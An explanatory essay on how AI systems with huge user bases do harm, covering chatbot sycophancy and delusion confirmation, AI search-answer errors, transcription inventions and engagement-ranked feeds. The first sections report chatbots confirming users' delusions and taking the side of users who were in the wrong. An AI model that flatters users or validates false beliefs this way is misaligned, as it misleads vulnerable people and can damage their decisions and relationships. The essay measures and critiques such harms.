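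Opus rated reality distortion potential as severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In these, Claude had typically confirmed a delusion or made something up. Some users believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Others claimed to be prophets or gods, and Claude agreed. Opus also classified the user as severely vulnerable in about one conversation in 300.

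The researchers estimated that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 daily conversations with severe reality distortion potential and 300,000 with severely vulnerable users. They assumed the 100 million figure and that other chatbots fail as often as Claude. They expect rates to vary a lot between companies, because models behave differently and attract different people. About 40% of Claude's conversations were about software development, where fewer than 1% had moderate or severe potential of any kind. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the share was about 8%. A chatbot that people use mainly for personal advice could therefore have a much higher rate than Claude, even if it gave the same quality of advice on each subject.

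OpenAI's rate of 0.07% and Anthropic's rate of 0.076% are similar only by coincidence. OpenAI's is the share of people with possible symptoms in a week, and Anthropic's is the share of conversations in which Claude's replies could badly mislead someone.

Opus found signs of actualized reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, which would be 48,000 a day at the same scale. Users thanked Claude for opening their eyes, and some ended relationships, canceled subscriptions or wrote documents based on what they now believed. Opus looked for actualized cases among both the severe cases and the more numerous moderate ones, so this figure doesn't show what share of severe cases ended in harm. In another 0.018% of conversations, users acted on Claude's guidance against their own values. Many of them regretted sending a message that Claude had written for them, often to a partner or relative.

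Users liked many of the conversations that worried the researchers. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Ratings were well below average only when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. These results suggest that OpenAI would rarely have learned of a user's growing delusion from the thumbs ratings behind GPT-4o's April 2025 update.

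The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited bad replies, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and let the preference model choose the best answer. Its choices were about as likely to be harmful in this way as answers picked at random. That's better than raw user approval would suggest, but it means training with this model wouldn't reliably remove the problem.

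The failure rate may also have risen as more people started using chatbots. In more than 500,000 user-rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm increased. It rose sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the researchers don't confidently attribute the rise to the new models. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the group of people who rate conversations may have changed.

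### False alarms

Both companies used automated detectors to find very rare events, and a detector that seems accurate can produce mostly false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 users, or 0.1%, are in crisis, and that a detector has 90% sensitivity (it catches 90% of the people in crisis) and 99% specificity (it correctly ignores 99% of everyone else). It flags 90 of the 100 people in crisis, but it also flags 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999 people. Only 90 of its 1,089 flags, about 8%, are right. Counting every flag as a real case would put 1.1% of users in crisis, eleven times the true share.

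Specificity matters much more than sensitivity here, because almost everyone is in the group where false alarms arise.

| Specificity | People flagged per 100,000 | Flags that are right | Apparent share in crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,089 | 8% | 1.09% |
| 99.9% | 190 | 47% | 0.19% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 90% | 0.10% |

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the conversations it is looking for, and it compares this to screening healthy people for a rare disease. It also says its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

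A detector with 99% specificity can't have produced OpenAI's 0.07% figure, though, because it would have flagged about 1% of users even if none of them were ill. Either OpenAI wrongly flags fewer than 0.07% of users, or it corrects its count for errors afterwards. The true number could still be quite different. Suppose that 0.07% is the share of users flagged, and that the detector catches 90% of real cases. If it wrongly flags one healthy user in 10,000, then about 530,000 people a week show signs of psychosis or mania. If it wrongly flags five in 10,000, the number falls to about 180,000. If instead it raised no false alarms but missed half the real cases, the number would be about 1.1 million. OpenAI's post gives neither the sensitivity nor the specificity, so outsiders can't tell which of these estimates is closest.

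In the Anthropic study, Opus rated about 1,140 of 110,233 conversations as having severe reality distortion potential. If just 1% of all the conversations were harmless ones that Opus wrongly rated as severe, they would account for about 1,100 of those. In a check of 50 conversations, Opus's ratings were identical to human ones 74% of the time and within one level of them 96% of the time. That is good agreement, but 50 conversations are too few to rule out a 1% error rate, since a model that wrongly flags one conversation in 100 has about a 60% chance of making no such mistake in 50.

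The evidence for the actualized cases is thinner because the researchers refined those detectors on only a handful of confirmed examples. They reply that a detector prone to false alarms would have produced many more detections in such a large sample. That rules out a very inaccurate detector, but some of the detections could still be wrong. Their range for actualized reality distortion, 0.045% to 0.052%, accounts only for chance in which conversations they sampled, not for the detector's mistakes.

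Some errors also push the rates down. The first screening model discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full ratings would have marked as moderate or severe for one of the three risks. People who act on bad advice often don't come back to tell Claude, and those who still believe something false can't report it as a mistake. For these reasons, the researchers think their actualized rates are probably too low. They also warn against treating any of their rates as precise, so the 0.076% figure for severe cases can fairly be read as around one conversation in a thousand.

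### What one bad conversation does

Researchers need an experiment to measure how chatbot conversations affect people, because counting the conversations doesn't show their effects. The experiment would randomly give some people a worse chatbot and compare them with the rest.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) put requests for advice to 11 leading models and found that the models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. The requests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of the posts. This kind of failure isn't rare, though each instance usually does much less damage than confirming a delusion.

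They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these disputes and read either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 participants chatted with an AI model for eight rounds about a real conflict of their own. The researchers set the model either to flatter them about as much as commercial chatbots do or not to flatter them. Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how right they felt and how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

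| Experiment | Felt more in the right | Less willing to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, reply in varying styles | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply said to come from a person or an AI | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | +25% | −10% |

The live chat, which is closest to ordinary use, produced the smallest effects, with willingness to make amends falling by about half a point out of seven. The results were the same whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical, and whether or not participants believed a person had written it, so telling users they're talking to an AI probably won't protect them. In a 2025 preprint, also titled *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues had reported that participants rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use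 it again.

The experiments show convincingly that flattery changes how people see a dispute, at least for a few minutes. They don't show how long the change lasts, or whether it stopped anyone from apologising, because participants reported only their intentions. In the live chats, only the participant described the conflict, so some of those who felt more in the right may have been right. Nobody in the experiments asked a friend instead. The models flattered people 49% more than human advisers did, which suggests that a friend would flatter less, but the human advice came largely from Reddit strangers and advice columnists, and friends are probably kinder.

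### What weeks of conversation do

In the largest early trial of longer use, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. They registered their questions and hypotheses in advance and paid each participant $100, according to the companion paper (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, 2025).

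People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people, a result that news reports and critics often cite as evidence of harm. But the researchers randomly assigned the topic and the type of chatbot, not the time people spent, so people who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have chosen to chat more. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps but can't account for later changes, such as something going wrong in the second week.

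Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly across the whole group. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as the holidays, caused these changes. The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are stronger evidence. Voice users fared slightly better than text users after adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, though this advantage shrank or reversed with heavy use, especially for the neutral voice. People assigned to personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those assigned to open-ended ones, but also less dependent on the chatbot.

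Newer trials have found little average effect in either direction. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested AI that tries to build a relationship with the user. It lifted people's mood for a while but made no measurable difference to their emotional health after a month. The estimated effect was zero, with a likely range from 0.05 standard deviations (SD) worse to 0.05 SD better, where one SD is the usual spread between people. Participants who had emotional conversations ended up in worse emotional health than others. The researchers think these people may have missed out on a benefit they could have had from other conversations, rather than being directly harmed.

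A smaller trial, summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), had 183 people either chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The trial found that the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. With about 90 people in each group, a trial would usually miss any effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, which is a large effect for three weeks of use.

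*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It linked sustained companionship with AI characters to lower wellbeing, partly through less contact with other people. The researchers used a statistical correction for the 63% who dropped out, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why people left. They also didn't assign anyone to use the app, so declining contact with friends may have led people to rely on it more.

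The trials' null results are reassuring about ordinary use but provide almost no evidence about rare crises. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07%, a group of 981 people would contain, on average, fewer than one person with signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If a chatbot doubled that risk, the trial would almost certainly miss it. The participants also used the chatbot for only about five minutes a day on average and 28 minutes at most, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot.

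Wide use also multiplies the good that chatbots do for some people. Fang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which chatbots made people less lonely and may even have helped prevent suicides. If a good reply helped 1% of the 1.2 million people a week who show signs of suicidal planning, that would be 12,000 people a week. So far, trials haven't found that such benefits last for the average user. Besides the month-long trial of relationship-building AI, Sharma and colleagues cite *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). But trials too small to detect rare harms can't detect rare benefits either, such as a prevented suicide.

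### Heavy and vulnerable users

The evidence suggests that some users run a higher risk than the average. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, most people used the chatbot for a few minutes a day, but a small group used it for far longer. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations carried a risk of distortion more often when the user seemed more vulnerable, attached or dependent. Signs of actual harm were most strongly linked to emotional attachment and to treating Claude as an authority. Cheng and colleagues found a similar but milder pattern, in which flattery had more effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective.

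Suppose 1% of users have a 5% chance of showing signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and everyone else has a 0.02% chance. The average is 0.07%, the same as OpenAI's estimate, but the small group's risk is 250 times everyone else's. A company could then do more good by protecting that 1% than by making the chatbot slightly safer for everyone. Ordinary users still face some risk. In the sycophancy experiments, flattery affected people's judgment whatever their age, personality or attitude to AI. Mild harm may therefore be spread across most users while severe harm falls mainly on a few.

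The weekly counts also don't show how many different people are affected over time. The yearly total would be 560,000 if the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, and about 29 million if they were different people each week. The true total must lie between the two, and where it lies affects what companies should do, because a few people in lasting trouble need sustained help, while many people in brief trouble mostly need the chatbot to respond well the first time. Anthropic's 76,000 conversations a day could likewise come from 76,000 people or from a much smaller number who return many times a day. The researchers could not tell which, because they looked at each conversation in isolation.

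## What do wrong answers cost when a middling model sits in a mass product?

The worst chatbot conversations seem to affect mainly a small group of vulnerable users, but anyone who looks something up can get a wrong answer. Google's AI Overviews, short answers that its software writes and places above the ordinary search results, had more than two billion monthly users by mid-2025. Google shows them by default, so people see them without choosing to use AI. Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* that Google builds Overviews on a lightweight version of Gemini, its family of language models, so most users don't get answers from the company's best model.

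### The New York Times test

The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI startup, to measure how often Google's AI Overviews are right. The newspaper's article, which also ran in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reports that Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, using questions from SimpleQA, an OpenAI test of short factual questions with one agreed answer. Overviews were correct 85% of the time in October and 91% in February, after Google had upgraded them from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

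Many of the mistakes were small. One Overview said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, when it opened in 1986. Another said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but linked to the Hall's list of members, which includes him.

The figures rest on fewer answers than the article suggests. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, explains that Oumi kept only searches where its software could find a passage for every citation. That left 1,609 questions for Gemini 3, or 37% of the set. Oumi could compare both models on only 158 questions, where errors fell from 11% to 6%, or from about 17 wrong answers to nine or ten. Chance could explain part of a difference that small.

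Oumi also checked whether the linked pages supported everything the Overview claimed. According to the Times, 37% of correct answers failed this check in October and 56% in February. Webb gives the same percentages as shares of all 158 answers, not just the correct ones. Either way, the newer model's answers were correct more often but harder to verify. Only 39% of the 1,609 Gemini 3 answers were both correct and fully supported.

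### Redoing the sum

The Times reported that Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour. An error rate of 10% would produce about 57 million wrong answers an hour, and the 9% rate that Oumi measured in February would produce about 51 million. Both estimates assume that every search shows an Overview and that Overviews are wrong as often on real searches as on SimpleQA questions.

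Many searches show no Overview. Pew Research Center found Overviews on 18% of the searches it studied in March 2025. Grossman and colleagues got them for 51.5% of a representative set of real queries in December 2025. By July 2026, the analytics firms Similarweb and Semrush put the share at 43% and 48%, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026). Chandler assumed 50% in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (2026) and estimated 616 million wrong answers a day, or about 26 million an hour.

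Nobody outside Google knows the error rate on real searches. The table shows how much the total depends on it. Oumi measured the 9% rate, and the lower rates are only for illustration.

| Share of searches with an Overview | Wrong answers per hour if 9% are wrong | If 3% are wrong | If 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 million | 17 million | 5.7 million |
| 48% | 25 million | 8.2 million | 2.7 million |
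| 43% | 22 million | 7.4 million | 2.5 million |
| 18% | 9.2 million | 3.1 million | 1.0 million |

Not every search shows an Overview, and correcting for this roughly halves the estimate of wrong answers, leaving it in the tens of millions an hour. But if 43% of searches show one, the estimate stays above ten million an hour only if at least 4% of real Overviews are wrong.

The error rate in everyday searches may be lower than Oumi's. Ortiz explains in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* that OpenAI's trainers kept only questions that had made GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 give a false answer. Searches for a shop's name or a capital city are much easier. However, Google tends to write Overviews for harder searches. Grossman and colleagues got one for 94.6% of complex explanatory questions and 17.4% of shopping keywords. Oumi also marked an Overview correct if it answered the question,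 even if it made false claims elsewhere.

### Google's objections and the missing comparison

Google told the Times that the study had "serious holes", because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. It also told Ortiz that Oumi had used one AI to grade another. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on a version that Google cleaned up, so errors in the test can't account for much of the 9%. Oumi's staff checked samples of the AI grading by hand and found few mistakes, though the one sample Webb describes has only 25 Overviews.

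The objection about real searches is stronger, and Webb doesn't really answer it. Maarten Sap, who studies language technology at Carnegie Mellon University, called it "somewhat valid", but argued that outsiders have to run such tests to avoid a conflict of interest. Google could answer the objection itself by grading a random sample of the Overviews it shows users. David Bader, a computer scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, points out that Google has published no independently verified accuracy figures.

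The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* notes that Oumi never tested whether people would have done better without Overviews, which may be the bigger gap. The study therefore gives a failure rate for the harm formula but no baseline, and web pages are often wrong too. The Times did find one search where the ordinary results were clearly better. When Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, the Overview said there were no credible reports of his death, directly above a newspaper headline about it.

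Researchers disagree about whether Overviews use better sources than ordinary search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found an average credibility score of 0.73 out of 1 for the websites that Overviews cited, against 0.61 for the rest of the first page. But it scored whole websites, not individual pages, and left out the many sites that had no rating. Grossman and colleagues found that Overviews drew less on government and educational sites than ordinary search did. Better sources don't guarantee a better answer, as the Yo-Yo Ma example shows.

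### Health answers

Wrong answers about health can do much more damage than wrong answers about museums. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far of Overviews on health. In September 2026, they asked Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which doctors list what a good reply to each question should include and avoid. Google returned an Overview for 96.4% of them. The researchers had GPT-4.1 grade the Overviews against the doctors' lists. On a sample, the model agreed with doctors slightly more than the doctors agreed with each other.

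| Test | Overviews tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Made a harmful or inaccurate claim that doctors had warned against | 2,065 | 22.2% |
| Passed a general check for false statements | 861 | 93.4% |
| Sent the user to care with the right urgency, in questions about emergencies | 413 | 94.9% |
| Share of available points for completeness | 2,922 | 21.6% |

The first two rows seem to conflict because the general check was less demanding. Of the Overviews that passed it, 28% still made a specific claim that doctors had warned against. In one question, the doctors had warned against advising blood tests every two weeks for a drug that could become toxic within days. However, most of the accuracy points that Overviews lost were for omissions.

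The 22.2% can't be multiplied by the number of Google's health searches. It covers only questions where a doctor had anticipated a particular mistake, and HealthBench's questions were written for chatbots, with a median length of 31 words. The main results held when the researchers kept only the shorter questions. They also found the Overviews' sources slightly less credible than the top five ordinary results on four of six measures, but they didn't grade the answers a person would have taken from the ordinary results.

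An earlier audit gives a partial comparison between AI Overviews and the older featured snippets, which are passages that Google copies from web pages and shows near the top of the results. For *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) ran 1,508 real searches about pregnancy and baby care. When both features appeared, they were inconsistent with each other in 33% of cases. Snippets were no better than Overviews at including safeguards, such as advice to see a doctor, which appeared in only 7% of snippets and 11% of Overviews.

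In January 2026, Google removed AI Overviews for some liver test searches after the Guardian found that they gave normal ranges without allowing for age, sex or ethnicity. A patient could have used such a range to dismiss an abnormal result. According to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026), the removal covered only specific phrases, and IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reports that slightly reworded searches could still bring up an Overview. None of these studies or investigations followed the people who read the answers, so they provide only error counts and a few examples of how an error might hurt someone.

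### Headlines, transcripts and news answers

Apple's notification summaries, which used AI to condense alerts on recent iPhones, reached a great many people. In December 2024 the feature turned a BBC alert into a false claim that the man charged with killing an American health insurance executive had shot himself. The BBC complained, other false headlines followed, and in January 2025 Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps. Apple never said how many summaries it had produced or how many were wrong. Readers who opened the story would have found the truth, but many people read only the alert, which appeared under the BBC's name.

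For speech transcription, by contrast, the failure rate has been measured, but the number of people affected is much less certain. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran about 13,000 short audio clips through Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model. In roughly 1% of them, Whisper added whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. The researchers judged 38% of these inventions to be harmful in themselves, for instance because they added violence to an innocent remark. Whisper invented text more often for speakers with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. These speakers also paused for longer.

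The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that Nabla's medical transcription tool, built on Whisper, had handled an estimated seven million visits. One percent of that is 70,000, but the 1% error rate is per clip, and a visit contains many clips. Nabla had also adapted the model for medical speech, so its rate could be lower. The tool deleted the original recordings, so doctors could check a transcript only against their memory.

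Newer tools also have a language model write the medical note from the transcript, which adds a second chance of error. For the 2025 paper *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences from such notes. They found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences, and they rated 44% of those inventions as serious enough to affect care if nobody corrected them. If these errors fell at random, a 30-sentence note would have about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one. But the 1.47% rate pools 18 versions of the software, and the best ones did considerably better. The researchers, who work for a company that makes such a tool, reported that refining it brought major errors below published rates for notes that people write. If that holds up in ordinary clinics,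 these tools could reduce harm even though they still make errors.

Answers about the news did worst. In 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, had journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries grade about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the answers, while 31% had seriously flawed sourcing and 20% had major problems with accuracy. Because the 45% includes sourcing problems, it isn't comparable with Oumi's 9%, which counts only wrong answers to a single question. In the Reuters Institute's survey that year, 7% of people who read news online used AI assistants for it each week. The journalists' test didn't measure what readers came to believe, or whether anyone voted, bought or did anything differently as a result.

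### How an error becomes harm

A wrong answer does damage when someone believes it, acts on it and can't easily undo the result.

People rarely check Overviews by following the links. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which analysed a panel's browsing, found that people clicked a source cited in an Overview in only about 1% of visits. Chandler cites Pew's finding that users clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits with an AI summary and in 15% without one. Low clicking doesn't prove that people were misled, since most may have got a correct answer and had no reason to read on. People can also notice a contradiction without clicking, as Punwasi did.

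Experiments are better evidence that wrong answers change what people believe. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) tested participants on health questions using ordinary links, an AI Overview or a chat assistant, and they were less often right when the Overview was wrong. Sap told Ortiz about another experiment, in which nearly 90% of participants trusted an answer that began with words of certainty, while about 90% chose to look it up themselves when it began with words of doubt. A small warning below a confident answer is probably less effective than doubt expressed in the answer itself. Gregory reported in the Guardian that Google was playing down its warnings about medical answers (*Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*).

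Even users who follow the links may not learn much. Agnoli and colleagues estimated that the cited pages supported only about 57% of the statements attached to them. Overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate, and those that cited nothing scored about the same as the rest. One Overview included advice for a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which appeared on none of the cited pages.

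Some people act on what they find online. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of pregnant women in which over 80% said that online information had a medium to very high influence on their decisions, while only 42% had checked such information with a doctor. The survey covered online information in general, so it doesn't show how many of the women acted on an Overview.

Whether people can undo the effects of a wrong answer depends on the subject. Someone who gives the wrong year for the Marley museum can correct it in a sentence. A patient who stays at home during a heart attack may not get another chance. The low rate of emergency answers that failed on urgency, 5.1% or about 21 of 413, therefore understates how serious those failures are. An invented sentence in a medical record can mislead the next doctor years later.

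Sometimes a wrong answer harms someone who never saw it and so could not check it. *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes two Munich publishers whom Overviews had falsely linked to scams and subscription traps. None of the linked sources made the connection, and the court found that the AI had mixed the publishers up with dishonest firms. The court treated Overviews as Google's own statements and issued a temporary injunction that bars Google from repeating the claims. Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). This case is among the clearest evidence of damage from a wrong Overview, and it came to light because the publishers had reputations to defend and could afford to sue.

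An invented example shows how much the amount of harm can differ from the number of errors. Suppose that Overviews give 616 million wrong answers a day, as Chandler calculated, and that one in 100 bears on an important decision. Suppose also that one in five users who get those answers believes them without checking, one in ten of the believers acts on the answer, and one in 100 of those actions does lasting damage. About 1,200 people a day would then suffer lasting damage. If each of the four fractions were a third as large, the number would be about 15, and if each were three times as large, it would be about 100,000. Without Overviews, some of those people would have found the same bad advice on a web page, so they should not be counted as added harm. Sap worries most about health searches, but says that this danger "is hard to study unless you know what queries people put into Google".

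## How do recommender systems with little capability do harm?

Recommender systems are the software that chooses and orders what each person sees on services such as Facebook, X and TikTok. They sort what other people have posted, so they produce no false sentences of their own that someone could check, as an AI Overview can. They had billions of users years before chatbots did, and they are the oldest large case of a system with little capability and enormous reach. Researchers still disagree about how much harm the sorting causes.

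### Predict, weight, sort

Facebook (2021) explained how it ranks posts through an invented user called Juan. The software first gathers every post he could see, such as a friend's new video of her morning run or an article from a page he follows. There are more than 1,000 of these per user on an average day. A lightweight model cuts the list to about 500, and larger models then predict the chance that Juan will like, comment on or share each one. The software multiplies each chance by a weight, adds up the results for each post and sorts the posts by their totals. A final pass varies the mix so that he doesn't get several videos in a row.

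score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

People at the company choose the weights. In January 2018 Facebook changed them to favour what it called meaningful social interactions, which in practice meant posts that got people talking. According to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal described in 2021, a like then earned one point, a plain reshare five and a substantial comment 30. The table applies those weights to two posts with invented probabilities.

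| Post | Like | Plain reshare | Substantial comment | Score if only likes count | Score with the 2018 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's running video | 20% | 1% | 1% | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Angry post about an election | 5% | 3% | 4% | 0.05 | 1.40 |

Juan is four times as likely to like the video as the angry post, but the recommender puts the angry post at the top of his feed because he is more likely to argue under it. A comment adds the same amount to a post's ranking score whether it is a thank-you or an insult.

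None of this needs general ability. Each model predicts one narrow thing, such as how likely a person is to press a particular button. Making these predictions in real time for more than two billion people is hard engineering, but the ranking models don't have to understand a post's argument or predict its effect on readers. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* describes a more recent version in similar terms, with models that select content "you're most likely to engage with".

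Facebook says it surveys users about which interactions they found meaningful and which posts were worth their time, and uses the answers to set its ranking weights. That should help when a feed wastes users' time. It does little for someone attacked in a popular post, because Facebook is surveying the people who read the post.

### Does engagement favour hostile posts?

The clearest measurement comes from a study of Twitter, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the top ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked for each of 806 American users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts those users followed. The users then rated all of the tweets in random order.

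The tweets Twitter's algorithm picked expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents than those in the plain list, by 0.24 standard deviations (SD). They also expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD overall and 0.75 SD among political tweets. Readers felt worse about their opponents after reading the algorithm's picks. They liked these picks very slightly more overall, but they liked the political ones less than the political tweets in the plain list. Twitter's internal tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so the tweets that kept people there weren't always the ones they said they wanted.

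Hostility itself may not increase engagement, though. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) found that political posts on X drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. About a third of the political posts their participants saw were hostile by the researchers' definition. An engagement ranking may therefore spread hostility mostly by spreading political posts.

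Critics of Facebook's 2018 change make the stronger charge that it led publishers and politicians to post angrier things. The Wall Street Journal reported that European parties had complained of this to Facebook's own researchers, and that one Polish party said its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative. Parties have reason to blame Facebook for their own negativity, so a later change in the other direction is better evidence. According to the Washington Post, when Facebook cut the weight of the angry-face reaction to zero in September 2020, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and that their activity didn't fall. Outsiders know this result only through leaked documents, but changing one number in the formula apparently prevented some harm.

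### Small effects on millions of people

Two of Facebook's own experiments show how reach multiplies an effect that no single user would notice.

*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) tested a reminder to vote on Facebook on 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections. About 60 million American adults saw the reminder at the top of their feeds, with an "I Voted" button and pictures of friends who had already clicked it. About 611,000 other users saw a version without the friends, and 613,000 saw no reminder. Among users who were matched with public voting records, those who saw their friends' pictures were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than those who saw no reminder. The version without pictures made no difference.

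From this they estimated that the reminder directly brought out about 60,000 voters. (Multiplying 0.39% by 60 million gives 234,000, but they counted only users they could match with voting records.) They estimated that another 280,000 people voted because a close friend had seen the reminder. The total of 340,000 was about 0.14% of the voting-age population.

Both parts of the total are uncertain. The direct effect had a standard error of 0.17 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.72 points, or about 9,000 to 110,000 voters. The larger, indirect part depends on an increase of 0.224 points for each close friend who saw the reminder, when chance alone could have produced up to 0.174. It also depends on a cut-off for "close" that the researchers call arbitrary. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment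 in the 2012 presidential election and again found that the reminder raised turnout.

A reminder to vote does no harm when everyone gets it, but it could swing a close election if a company showed it only to one candidate's supporters. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. If the reminder raises turnout by 0.39 percentage points, showing it to about 138,000 of those supporters could produce 537 votes. Bond and his colleagues included every adult American user who logged in that day, so they did not target one side.

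The other experiment, in January 2012, changed the feed itself. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports a week-long study of 689,003 users. For one group, Facebook hid some of their friends' posts that contained positive words, and for another, it hid some that contained negative words. Each group had a control group that lost a similar share of posts at random.

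When Facebook hid positive posts, the share of positive words in what people wrote fell by 0.1 percentage points, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect, of about the same size. The effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations. The researchers argued that even the smallest effect mattered, because at Facebook's size in early 2013 it would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in status updates.

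That total is small per person. Participants wrote a little under 200 words each that week, so a fall of 0.1 percentage points means about one fewer positive word for every five people. Word counts are also an imperfect measure of feelings. The software would score "not happy" as positive, and people may match the tone of their friends' posts without feeling any different. The total multiplies a small effect by a very large number of people but includes no estimate of severity, so it doesn't measure harm. The same problem affects the dispute over social media and mental health.

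The experiment became notorious, though, because Facebook had never asked the users for permission. Verma, the editor of the journal that published it, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the federal rules on human subjects. He was still concerned that the company may not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out.

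### Myanmar

The most serious accusation against Facebook's ranking concerns the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. Starting in August 2017, the army drove more than 700,000 of them into Bangladesh and carried out mass killings, for which UN investigators said its generals should face genocide charges. Most people in Myanmar who were online used the internet mainly through Facebook.

The UN's fact-finding mission on Myanmar reported in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred and that the company had responded slowly and ineffectively. The mission did not say how much violence the posts had caused, but called for an independent examination of the question. It also regretted that Facebook could not provide figures on hate speech in Myanmar. Later that year, Facebook conceded that it had not done enough to stop people using its service to incite violence.

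In 2022 Amnesty International went further, arguing that Facebook's algorithms had actively amplified hatred of the Rohingya and that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had therefore contributed substantially to the atrocities. Its evidence included interviews with refugees and Meta's internal documents. The documents show staff knew that engagement ranking could favour divisive posts. They are weaker evidence of what ranking did in Myanmar, where nobody outside the company has been able to compare the feeds people saw with those they would have seen without it.

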